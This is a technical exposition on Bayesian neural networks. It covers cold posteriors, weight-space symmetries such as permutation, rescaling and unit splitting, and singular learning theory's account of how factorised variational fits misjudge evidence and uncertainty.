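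For the two-weight example, $T = 51/101$, or about 0.5, makes the variance along the sum exactly right, but the variance along the difference goes from 51 times too small to 101 times too small. With 1,024 weights the required temperature is 0.011, and the side effect is much worse. Cooling reduces the variance in the directions that the data do not constrain from 0.91, which is close to the correct value of 1, to 0.0099. One temperature multiplies every variance by the same factor, so in this example correcting the variance in the direction that the data constrain makes it less accurate in all the others.

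People usually choose the temperature $T$ on held-out data that resemble the training data, where a low temperature performs better. That temperature is too low for the unfamiliar inputs that the same network may later have to flag.

### Tests on regression problems and a small network

Odgers and colleagues first checked these predictions on the shared-direction problem, averaging over 10,000 simulated datasets. For test inputs along the data direction, the best temperature was below 1 with both 2 and 1,024 weights, and much lower with 1,024. With 1,024 weights, the uncooled fit predicted far worse than a single set of weights with no epistemic uncertainty, so cooling too much was a smaller mistake than not cooling. For test inputs at right angles to the data, a temperature above 1 helped with 2 weights, and a temperature near 1 was best with 1,024.

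Their next test fits the function $\mathrm{sinc}(x)$, a central peak with ripples on either side, using a weighted sum of bell-shaped basis functions. The basis functions are wide relative to the spacing of the data, so neighbouring ones carry almost the same information. With 16 basis functions, the independent fit is close to the exact posterior. With 1,024, the exact posterior hardly changes, but the independent fit's credible band becomes far too wide where there is data. The extra functions add weights without adding anything new to learn, as in the table for $P$ weights.

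They then used 500 basis functions on real regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark problems. To create out-of-distribution inputs, they sorted each dataset by one feature and held out part of the range. For each of 15 random splits, they searched 100 temperatures for the one whose predictions came closest to the exact posterior's, under several measures of closeness. On training data and in-distribution test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every measure. On out-of-distribution data, it was always higher than on in-distribution data, and often above 1. These temperatures were chosen to match the exact posterior of the same model, so they need not give the best forecasts if the model itself is wrong.

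There is much less evidence for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks of depth 2, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512, on points from a sine wave. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network had considerably wider credible intervals over the region where it had data. The linear theory predicts this, but the evidence is only preliminary because no exact posterior was available for comparison. Part of the widening might come from the larger network's true posterior or from IVON's settings. There are two other reasons to expect the effect in neural networks. The training loss of a deep network typically curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, and this same structure causes the problem in linear regression. Coker and colleagues also prove that certain mean-field networks revert to the prior as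 their width grows.

### Rival explanations of the cold posterior effect

Bayesian neural networks often predict better at $T < 1$, which is puzzling because $T = 1$ should be best with a correct model and exact inference. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) named this the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They drew weights with a sampler that adds noise to gradient steps, instead of using a mean-field fit. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly below $T = 0.1$, and the results at $T = 10^{-4}$ were still better than at $T = 1$. Excess variance from independent Gaussians cannot explain that experiment, but it may well explain some of the earlier variational work they collected, in which researchers had multiplied the KL term by factors from $1/2$ down to $10^{-5}$.

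One rival explanation is that the likelihood is wrong. Aitchison points out that the makers of image datasets discard ambiguous pictures. If a picture enters the dataset only when $S$ labellers agree, the probability of its label is the single-labeller probability raised to the power $S$, which acts like a temperature of roughly $1/S$. He tested this on galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, and by about 20% on randomly chosen images. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) produced the effect by curating data artificially but did not find it in a real curated dataset, so curation is probably not the main cause in general.

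Data augmentation has stronger support as an explanation. When a network is trained on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, the likelihood no longer matches the number of independent observations. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' image experiment with the original code and found that the effect disappeared without augmentation. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the mismatch. Still, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), accounting for augmentation does not remove the whole effect in some models.

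The prior may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. Its influence relative to the data is greatest in small datasets, so Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of different sizes to see how the best temperature changed. Their results link the effect strongly to the prior, and they conclude that data curation, augmentation and a poor prior can each produce it alone. The effect can also appear when inference is exact, for instance in Gaussian process regression with too high an assumed noise level. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) interprets the effect more generally as a sign of underfitting, and lowering $T$ as equivalent to choosing a likelihood and prior that fit the data better. This interpretation is compatible with the linear-regression account, because excess predictive variance on the training data is one form of underfitting.

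If factorised fits are a separate cause, cooling should help them even without augmentation but do little for an accurate sampler on the same kind of problem. The evidence fits this fairly well. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation to classify film reviews, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures tested. The best test of mean-field fits so far is *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), which trained image classifiers on three datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Bayes by Backprop and IVON both showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that train several interacting networks showed a weaker one. Switching among four families of prior made almost no difference.

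Cheng and colleagues also tested a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around one trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Their version keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which in linear regression gives exactly the fit $s_i^2 = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$. It should therefore also benefit from cooling, but the results were mixed and depended on the performance measure. They used three random seeds per setting and chose hyperparameters by accuracy, which may have favoured settings with poor uncertainty estimates.

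The sampler results also limit how far the advice about unfamiliar inputs generalises. On images with added noise, lower temperatures made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions considerably more robust, whereas in the UCI tests higher temperatures often worked better away from the training data. Odgers and colleagues measured agreement with the exact posterior, which does not guarantee accuracy. On heavily corrupted images, the near-exact posterior was less accurate than an ordinary trained network.

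Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then work on simple priors. In their experiments, Bayes by Backprop and IVON remained the weakest methods even at their best temperatures. This would be expected if the missing covariances matter, because temperature changes the size of a factorised posterior but not its shape.

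## Listing the weight changes that leave the function alone

In the linear examples, an independent Gaussian was too wide in one direction and too narrow in another when two weights had the same effect on the output. A neural network has many redundancies of this kind. More data removes some of them but never the others, and a Gaussian prior removes only part of what remains.

A small network shows nearly all of them. It has $p$ inputs and one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Without constant offsets, the output is

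$$f_w(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_m^\top x),$$

where unit $m$ has a vector $u_m$ of $p$ incoming weights and one output weight $a_m$, so that $P = M(p+1)$. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and the same variance $\tau^2$ for every weight, the prior density depends only on the sum of the squared weights. A change of weights that preserves both the function and this sum therefore leaves the posterior density exactly as it was.

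### Permutations and sign flips

As in the electricity network, exchanging two hidden units leaves the function the same. A layer of $M$ units has $M!$ orders, all with the same sum of squared weights, so a Gaussian prior gives them equal density unless its variances differ between units. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2024) writes the posterior as an equal mixture over all these orders. The incoming weights of every unit in a layer therefore have the same marginal distributions, which describe the units as a group rather than any particular unit. A fit that covers only one order loses no predictions, because the other orders give the same functions.

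If the activation is odd, as tanh is, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and output weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) counts $2^M$ copies from these flips in a layer of $M$ units. For the electricity network, flips and permutations together give each posterior peak up to $2^{50} \times 50!$ copies, or about $3.4 \times 10^{79}$. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) that, as a result, every weight that can flip has a posterior mean of exactly zero, whatever the data.

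ReLU is not odd, so a single unit cannot flip freely, but a group sometimes can. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, reversing a unit's incoming weights changes the output by a linear term, and several units can reverse together if their linear terms cancel. With offsets allowed, for example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) + 2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$$

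for every $x$. The squared weights on the two sides differ only in the output offset, which is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. A unit Gaussian prior therefore gives the right-hand version a log density 2 nats higher.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether the known symmetries connect two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. The test groups each network's units by the location of their kink, the surface where the weighted sum is zero. Within each group, it adds up the output weights, each multiplied by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector. The symmetries connect the two networks if and only if these totals agree at every kink and the leftover linear functions also agree.

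### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying $u_m$ by any $c > 0$ and dividing $a_m$ by $c$ leaves a ReLU unit's contribution unchanged at every input. This symmetry is continuous, so each unit has a curve of equivalent weights. A Gaussian prior breaks the symmetry because its density varies along the curve. For example, a unit with $u = a = 1$ computes the same function as one with $u = 10$ and $a = 0.1$, but their squared weights sum to 2 and 100.01, so the second has a log density 49 nats lower under a unit-variance prior. The density is highest where $|u_m| = |a_m|$.

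The likelihood is still constant along the curve, so only the prior limits how far the posterior spreads along it, and more data do not narrow that spread. Training does not reliably find the balanced point. Laurent and colleagues proved that each network has a single best rescaling under weight decay. They then trained image classifiers with 392 weights, and none reached that rescaling, because the pull of weight decay was weaker than the noise in the gradient steps.

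*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys similar symmetries in larger architectures. Batch normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its incoming weights, so rescaling them requires no compensating change elsewhere. In a transformer, attention scores depend only on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the scores unchanged. For an attention head of dimension 64, this gives 4,096 continuous directions. Of these, 2,016 are rotations, which preserve the sum of squared weights and so leave the density under a Gaussian prior unchanged.

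### Dead units and surplus units

A ReLU unit is dead on the training data if its weighted sum is negative at every training input. Suppose the recorded temperatures run from $-5$ to 35 degrees and one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-10 - x)$. Its output weight $a$ has no effect on any training prediction, so $a$ keeps its prior distribution. The incoming weights can also change as long as the kink stays below $-5$. These weights can vary continuously without changing the predictions on the training data, but predictions at other inputs can change. At $-20$ degrees, for example, the unit adds $10a$ to the predicted demand.

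If a unit's output weight is exactly zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output at any input. The same is true of the incoming weights of several units that share a kink and whose contributions cancel.

If the network has surplus units, a unit that the function needs can also be split in two. Two copies, with weights $(\sqrt{c}\,u, \sqrt{c}\,a)$ and $(\sqrt{1-c}\,u, \sqrt{1-c}\,a)$, replace the original unit with weights $(u, a)$. The copies contribute fractions $c$ and $1-c$ of the original unit's output and of its squared weights. Any $c$ between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same function and the same prior density.

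| Change of weights | Type | Inputs at which it has no effect | Under a Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting units | Discrete, $M!$ | All | Density unchanged |
| Flipping signs (tanh) | Discrete, $2^M$ | All | Density unchanged |
| Reversing a cancelling group (ReLU) | Discrete | All | Can change through the offset |
| Rescaling a unit (ReLU) | Continuous, 1 per unit | All | Density highest at balance |
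| Moving a dead unit's weights | Continuous | Training inputs | Spread comes from the prior |
| Other shifts that the data miss | Continuous | Training inputs, to first order | Variance equals prior variance |
| Splitting a unit into $k$ copies (ReLU) | Continuous, $k-1$ | All | Density unchanged |

### Counting what the data can constrain

The Fisher information matrix gives a general way to find the continuous changes. It measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the weights:

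$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, w)}\Big[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x_n, w)\; \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x_n, w)^\top\Big].$$

For a network with one output and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information matrix is $F = J^\top J / \sigma^2$, where row $n$ of the $N \times P$ matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $f_w(x_n)$ with respect to the weights. The Fisher kernel space is the set of directions $\delta$ with $F\delta = 0$. Since $\delta^\top F \delta = \|J\delta\|^2/\sigma^2$, these are exactly the directions with $J\delta = 0$. A small step along any of them leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order.

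With $N$ scalar observations and $P$ weights, $J\delta = 0$ is a set of $N$ linear equations in $P$ unknowns, so at least $P - N$ independent directions around any given weights are unconstrained. The electricity network has 151 weights and 100 observations, so it has at least 51 such directions.

With 200 well-spread temperatures, that network's kernel space could shrink to zero dimensions, because the exact symmetries of a tanh network without surplus units are discrete. In a ReLU network, each working unit contributes at least one kernel direction however large the dataset is, because the network's output has zero derivative at every input along the direction that changes $u_m$ by $u_m$ and $a_m$ by $-a_m$.

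The count is less useful for classifiers, because $J$ has one row per output for each example. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) trained a network of 270,000 weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images and ten classes. $J$ then has 500,000 rows, more than the number of weights, so the count no longer guarantees that its null space contains any nonzero directions. *VIKING*, which builds its posterior on the null space, instead uses one row per image, the gradient of that image's loss. This leaves at least 220,000 directions for a network of this size, but they preserve only each image's loss and may change some of its ten outputs.

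Around a trained network, a Gaussian approximation of the posterior has precision $J^\top J/\sigma^2 + I/\tau^2$. The data term vanishes in the kernel of $J$, so the posterior variance there equals the prior variance, $\tau^2$. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity. This result relies on treating the network as linear in its weights, but a straight step of ordinary size can leave the curve along which the function stays constant. For one unit with $u = a = 1$, the kernel direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a step of length $t$ along it changes the product $ua$ from 1 to $1 - t^2/2$. With a unit prior, $t$ has variance 1, so the average slope $ua$ is 0.5 instead of 1.

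Roy and colleagues measured the damage this does on handwritten digits, using a network of 44,000 weights. Weights drawn from a Gaussian of this type gave 14.6% accuracy in the real network and 92.6% in the linearised network, where kernel steps leave the training outputs exactly fixed. Adding data, which shrank the kernel, also reduced the problem in their experiments. Restoring the missing covariances is therefore not always enough, because a Gaussian with the right local covariance still follows a straight line where the equivalent weights lie on a curve.

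### How a split neuron divides its weight

Rügamer's *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formula for the posterior along the curve that splitting produces. The paper assumes that a ReLU network with $M^*$ hidden units generated the data, and it fits one with $M > M^*$. Both networks have one hidden layer and no offsets. The paper also assumes that no smaller network computes the true function, that no two of the true network's incoming weight vectors lie on the same line, and that the inputs fill a region of the full input space. The prior is Gaussian with one variance for all weights.

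Rügamer concludes that every exact copy of the true function consists of split true units plus units that contribute nothing. That overlooks the cancelling groups described above. Three units with output weight 1 and equally long incoming vectors 120 degrees apart satisfy all the assumptions, yet reversing all three vectors leaves the function unchanged. The formula therefore describes only the copies made by splitting. Among those with the smallest sum of squared weights, the $k$ units that stand in for one true unit have weights $\sqrt{c_1}, \ldots, \sqrt{c_k}$ times the true ones. The shares $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Rügamer, following Kobialka and colleagues, derives a symmetric Dirichlet distribution for them, with density

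$$p(c_1, \ldots, c_k) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{k} c_m^{\gamma - 1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p+1}{2}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ comes from the volume of weight space available at each value of $c$. Each copy is a vector of $p+1$ weights whose length is proportional to $r = \sqrt{c}$, and the volume available at length $r$ grows as $r^p$. The prior does not favor any split, because the squared lengths sum to a constant. Changing variables from $r$ to $c$ turns $r^p$ into $c^{p/2}$ and contributes a further factor of $c^{-1/2}$, giving $c^{(p-1)/2} = c^{\gamma-1}$. This exponent does not depend on the number of observations, so more data determine the true unit more precisely without constraining how it is split among its copies.

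The derivation of the Dirichlet parameter $(p+1)/2$ has a weak step. The set of exact copies has zero volume, so the distribution along it depends on the shape of the neighbourhood used to approach it. Rügamer uses a tube of equal width everywhere, which weights all points $(r_1, \ldots, r_k)$ on the sphere equally and would make the parameter $1/2$. The factor $r^p$, which gives $(p+1)/2$, requires a neighbourhood with a fixed angle around each copy's direction, so that it widens as $r$ grows. The simulations are therefore better evidence for $(p+1)/2$ than the derivation.

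In those simulations the true network had 5 units and 5 standard Gaussian inputs, the noise had standard deviation 1, and the sample size ranged from 64 to 16,384. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 units. Each Markov chain started from a separately trained network, ran the No-U-Turn Sampler (a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) and kept 1,000 draws. Rügamer matched every unit in every draw to the true unit with the most similar incoming direction and computed its share.

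The distributions of single shares agreed closely with the theory for groups of 2 to 14 copies. The mean and mean square of the copies' relative lengths also agreed closely, and their estimates moved closer to the theoretical curves as the sample grew. The comparison is mostly visual, and units can be matched to true ones only in artificial data. Surplus units did little harm to predictions. With 2,048 observations, the sampled networks' prediction error was 0.203 with 5 units and 0.204 with 40.

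The formula also holds only for a fixed assignment of fitted units to true ones. There are 5,103,000 ways to assign ten fitted units to five true ones so that each true unit has at least one. The pieces of weight space for different assignments touch only where some share is zero. The formula does not give the probability of each piece, but the learning coefficient is relevant to it.

With $p = 5$ and two copies, $\gamma = 3$. Each share has mean $1/2$ and variance

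$$\frac{k-1}{k^2(k\gamma + 1)} = \frac{1}{4 \times 7} = \frac{1}{28},$$

a standard deviation of 0.19. The covariance between the shares is $-1/28$, so their sum has variance $1/28 + 1/28 - 2/28 = 0$, as it must. Now draw the two shares independently from these same, correct marginals. The variance of the sum becomes $2/28$ and its standard deviation 0.27. A unit that should add 200 to the output adds 200 give or take 53, and the network no longer computes the function that the data determined. If the parameter were $1/2$, the standard deviation would be 0.5, so the conclusion does not depend on the disputed step.

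A factorised fit must either keep that error or narrow its distributions over the weights. For the sum to have a standard deviation of 0.02, each share would need a standard deviation of 0.014, about one-thirteenth of the true value. The example also understates the factorised fit's error, because all six weights of a copy share the factor $\sqrt{c}$, and drawing those six from independent Gaussians would change the copy's direction too.

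The weight correlations that preserve a function can each look negligible. Kobialka and colleagues analyse a linear network, $f_w(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\, x$, whose data fix the slope at $\beta$. In the posterior, every weight has mean 0 and a variance close to the prior's, and the two weights in each pair have covariance $\beta/M$. With $M = 100$ and $\beta = \tau = 1$, each correlation is only about 0.01, so someone inspecting the covariance matrix might reasonably conclude that it was diagonal. But drawing all the weights independently replaces a slope of exactly 1 with a random slope of mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

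### Is this spread epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether any epistemic uncertainty remains when the function is known exactly but its weights are not. On the predictive view, epistemic uncertainty is $\mathrm{Var}_w(f_w(x))$, so none remains. Rügamer shows that this variance goes to zero at every input as the posterior concentrates on one function, even if the weight covariance stays large or diverges. The mutual information between weights and predictions, another common measure, is also unaffected by weight changes that leave the function alone.

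Rügamer's alternative measures uncertainty by summing the variances of all the weights. In a deep linear network with $P$ weights and prior variance $\tau^2$, this sum is $P\tau^2$ after infinitely many observations. In the simulations without surplus units, predictive variance fell as data arrived, while the total weight variance stayed constant. The total weight variance vanished within a single ordering of the units, so permutations accounted for all of it.

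The weight-variance view measures uncertainty by $P\tau^2$, which depends on the width and prior that the analyst chose. A network with twice as many weights therefore has twice the uncertainty, even though the analyst knows just as much about electricity demand. The predictive view is better for anyone who uses only the predictions, but weight variance matters for procedures that use the weights.

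One example is continual learning, in which a network learns a second task without losing the first. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that were important for the first task, as measured by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Rügamer found that, in a network with 20 units where 5 would do, this measure inflated the importance of groups of copies about sevenfold, which restricted the network too much. The diagonal treats each copy as if the others were fixed, much as the independent fit did with duplicate weights in linear regression. Correcting for redundancy lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125 and helped at every penalty strength tested.

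These weight changes also complicate checking whether a sampler has converged. The usual statistic, $\hat R$, compares the variance between Markov chains with the variance within them. Chains that start in different orderings of the units rarely switch between them. In Rügamer's runs, the expected number of switches was below one per chain. $\hat R$ computed on the weights can therefore indicate non-convergence long after the chains' predictions agree. A related experiment with 40 units added labelled data in rounds, up to 16,384 examples. Uncertainty measured on the weights barely changed, while the measure based on the function crossed the chosen threshold at round 5. Using a drop in weight variance as the stopping rule would have meant collecting labels beyond that round. Rügamer presents both experiments as demonstrations, not benchmarks.

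Interpretability researchers have a similar problem because they interpret the activity of hidden units. Theiss and colleagues constructed wide networks that compute exactly the same function, but the patterns of similarity between inputs in their hidden layers are nearly uncorrelated between networks.

### Flat everywhere or flat only on the data

The dispute concerns directions in weight space that change no prediction at any input. Directions that leave predictions unchanged only on the training data carry uncertainty on either view. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) illustrates these with a quadratic, which has three coefficients, fitted to two points. If the points are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, adding any multiple of $x^2 - 1$ to the curve changes neither fitted value, but it changes the prediction at $x = 3$ by 8 times that multiple.

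The model is linear in its coefficients, so the linear regression formulas give the predictive variance exactly. Each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is 201, and each fitted variance is $1/201$.

| Input | Exact predictive variance | Independent fit | Fitted / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ (training point) | 0.0100 | 0.0149 | 1.5 |
| $x = 3$ | 32.2 | 0.45 | 1/71 |

Nearly all the exact variance at $x = 3$ comes from a single kernel direction. The independent fit removes most of that variance, as it did for the variance of the difference between duplicate weights.

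A kernel direction $\delta$ affects the prediction at a new input $x_*$, to first order, if the derivative of $f_w(x_*)$ along $\delta$ is nonzero. This derivative is zero at every input for a rescaling or a split, but it can be nonzero for the quadratic or for a dead unit that becomes active at $x_*$. Miani and colleagues prove that, in the linearised network, a posterior confined to the kernel space has zero variance at the training inputs and positive variance at $x_*$ if the gradient at $x_*$ is not a linear combination of the training gradients. Roy and colleagues prove that, without linearisation, the variance at $x_*$ is positive if some smooth path of weights changes the prediction at $x_*$ while keeping all the training predictions fixed.

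An input can have positive variance without being unfamiliar. Even a new input close to the training data usually has a gradient slightly different from all the others, which is enough to give it positive variance, so only the size of the variance separates it from a distant input. The dimension of the kernel space does not indicate that size. For example, a ReLU network with 5 inputs and 40 working units has 240 weights, so 100 observations leave at least 140 kernel directions, but at least 40 of these are rescalings that change no prediction anywhere.

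## Measuring what degeneracy does to the evidence

The evidence $p(\mathcal{D})$ is a better measure than the number of free directions in weight space for judging how much those directions matter to a variational fit. It grows with the prior probability of weights that fit the data well.

### Why the Gaussian approximation fails

The usual large-sample argument replaces the log-likelihood near its peak $w_0$ with a quadratic whose curvature is the Fisher matrix $F$. The integral over weights then has a closed form:

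$$\int \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (w-w_0)^\top F\,(w-w_0)\big)\,dw = \frac{(2\pi)^{P/2}}{\sqrt{\det F}}.$$

Every entry of $F$ is a sum over the $N$ observations, so $\det F$ grows as $N^P$ and the negative log evidence contains a penalty of $\frac{P}{2}\log N$, or $\frac{1}{2}\log N$ per weight.

If $F$ has a kernel, its determinant is zero and the formula gives infinity. Adding the prior's curvature makes the integral finite again, and the penalty becomes half the rank of $F$ times $\log N$. This works along a smooth valley of equally good weights, but it fails where valleys cross. Suppose a model outputs $w_1 w_2$ and the true output is zero. At the origin, where the valleys $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$ cross, both derivatives vanish, so $F = 0$ and the corrected formula gives no penalty. The actual penalty is close to $\frac12 \log N$.

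### Watanabe's expansion

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead of curvature. A model is "singular" in this sense if its weights are non-identifiable or its Fisher matrix is not invertible; the word has nothing to do with low-rank covariance matrices. Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence, per observation, from the true distribution of the data to the one that the weights $w$ predict, and suppose some weights achieve $K = 0$. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of weights with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

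$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the prior probability of good weights falls as we require a closer fit. Requiring a fit 100 times closer divides that probability by about $100^\lambda$. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that is 1 for a single smooth valley and can be larger where equally wide valleys cross. A larger $m$ means that good weights are slightly more plentiful.

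Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states Watanabe's theorem in the form

$$-\log p(\mathcal{D}) = N S_N + \lambda \log N - (m-1)\log\log N + O_p(1).$$

Here $S_N$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the data under the true distribution, and the last term stays bounded in probability as $N$ grows. A model with identifiable weights and an invertible Fisher matrix has $\lambda = P/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the usual penalty. In a singular model $\lambda$ can be far smaller. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) includes the example of a layer of 280 tanh units where the true function is zero. The layer has 560 weights, so $P/2 = 280$, but $\lambda$ is only 8.36.

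The local value of $\lambda$ can vary across the set of perfect weights. As $N$ grows, the posterior moves towards the parts of the set where $\lambda$ is smallest.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives that the negative ELBO equals the negative log evidence when $q$ is the exact posterior. The exact and variational penalties are therefore directly comparable.

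### A diagonal valley and two crossing valleys

Two small examples have the same $\lambda$ but very different variational penalties. Both use two weights with unit Gaussian priors. To keep sampling noise out of the comparison, we replace the log-likelihood, measured relative to the truth, with its expected value $-N K(w)$, as *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) does.

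In the first example $K = (w_1 + w_2)^2$. This is the earlier model of two duplicate hidden units, with noise variance $1/2$. The perfect weights form a diagonal line, $w_1 = -w_2$, and the set with $K \le \varepsilon$ is a strip of width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. The posterior is Gaussian, with precision $1 + 4N$ along the sum and 1 along the difference. The exact penalty and that of the best independent Gaussian, which has $s_i^2 = 1/(1+2N)$, are

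$$\tfrac12 \log(1 + 4N) \approx \tfrac12\log N + 0.69, \qquad \log(1 + 2N) \approx \log N + 0.69.$$

The independent fit must narrow its distribution over each weight to the width of the valley. This adds a penalty of $\frac12 \log N$ per weight, as if the model had no degeneracy. Non-Gaussian factors would not help, because the best factorised approximation to a Gaussian is itself Gaussian. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would remove the whole gap, because the loss would then depend on only one coordinate. The rotation would not change $\lambda$.

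In the second example $K = (w_1 w_2)^2$, and the perfect weights are the two axes. Again $\lambda = 1/2$, but the valleys cross at the origin, so $m = 2$. The exact penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac12 \log N - \log(\log N + 2.20) + 1.27.$$

For independent Gaussians with mean zero, the penalty is $N s_1^2 s_2^2 + \frac12\sum_i (s_i^2 - 1 - \log s_i^2)$. Its only minimum is at $s_1^2 = s_2^2 \approx 1/\sqrt{2N}$, where it equals about $\frac12\log N - 0.15$. The independent fit now has the correct leading term and misses only the $\log\log N$ term.

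| $N$ | Diagonal: exact | Diagonal: best independent fit | Crossing: exact | Crossing: best independent fit | Crossing: fit along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.30 | 1.65 | 2.22 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 9.90 | 3.44 | 4.46 | 4.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 14.51 | 5.40 | 6.76 | 7.25 |

The penalties are in nats. The last column is for a Gaussian that keeps the prior's variance of 1 for $w_1$ and narrows the variance of $w_2$ to $1/(1+2N)$. It covers only one valley, yet its ELBO is only about half a nat below the best. The best fit is a round Gaussian at the crossing that covers neither valley properly. At $N = 10{,}000$ it gives each weight a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.175 in the true posterior, whose arms extend far along both axes.

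The ELBO is a poor detector of missing branches in general. A distribution that copies half of the posterior exactly and omits the other half has a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

### Weights to narrow and directions to narrow

The two examples suggest a simple way to estimate the penalty in larger models. Near a point where the loss is quadratic, the exact penalty is $\frac12 \log N$ times the rank of $F$, which is the number of directions that the data constrain. For an independent Gaussian, the penalty is $\frac12 \log N$ times the number of weights with a nonzero diagonal entry $F_{ii}$. Degeneracy therefore lowers the independent Gaussian's penalty only where the free directions lie along weight axes.

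An independent Gaussian can account for some degeneracies, but not for rescaling. The weights of a dead ReLU unit add nothing to the penalty, and neither do the incoming weights of a unit whose output weight is zero. But if a ReLU unit with one incoming weight $w_1$ and output weight $w_2$ must produce a slope of 1, the weights that do so lie on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. The exact penalty is then about $\frac12\log N$, while an independent Gaussian gives about $\log N$ wherever on the curve it is centred.

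Crossings also stop being harmless when there are many of them. In the exact posterior for the 280 tanh units whose true function is zero, large contributions from different units can cancel. A fit with independent units cannot represent this cancellation, so it must make each contribution small separately, which adds $\frac12\log N$ to the penalty per unit. For large $N$ the total penalty is about $140\log N$, compared with an exact penalty of $8.36\log N$.

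The same arithmetic is consistent with a theorem about linear networks. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) prove that for a linear network with one hidden layer, a single output and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the best mean-field fit has at most one hidden unit with a nonzero mean. With $d$ inputs, the penalty is $\frac{d+1}{2}\log N$ for such a unit but only $\frac12\log N$ for a unit with mean zero, so spreading the function over several units would increase the total penalty. The exact posterior has no such bias toward a single unit.

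### What theorems cover

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove the most general result about variational evidence in singular models. It relies on Hironaka's theorem from algebraic geometry: near its zeros, any analytic $K$ becomes a product of powers after a suitable change of coordinates. In the new coordinates $\xi$,

$$K = \xi_1^{2k_1}\cdots\xi_P^{2k_P}, \qquad \text{prior density} \propto b(\xi)\,\xi_1^{h_1}\cdots\xi_P^{h_P},$$

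where $b$ is positive. The learning coefficient is the smallest of the numbers $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and the multiplicity is how many coordinates tie for the smallest. The crossing example already has this form, with $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, which gives two tied values of $1/2$.

In these coordinates, the paper proves that, for any number of weights, some factorised distribution has an ELBO of at least $-\lambda\log N - C$, where $C$ is a constant. With two coordinates, this is the best achievable order, so a factorised fit never recovers the $\log\log N$ term. The factors have non-Gaussian densities proportional to $\xi^h e^{-\beta \xi^{2k}}$. If the two values are equal, the best fit is at the crossing, as it was with Gaussians. If they differ, as for $K = \xi_1^2\xi_2^4$, the best fit lies along the wider valley and leaves out the other.

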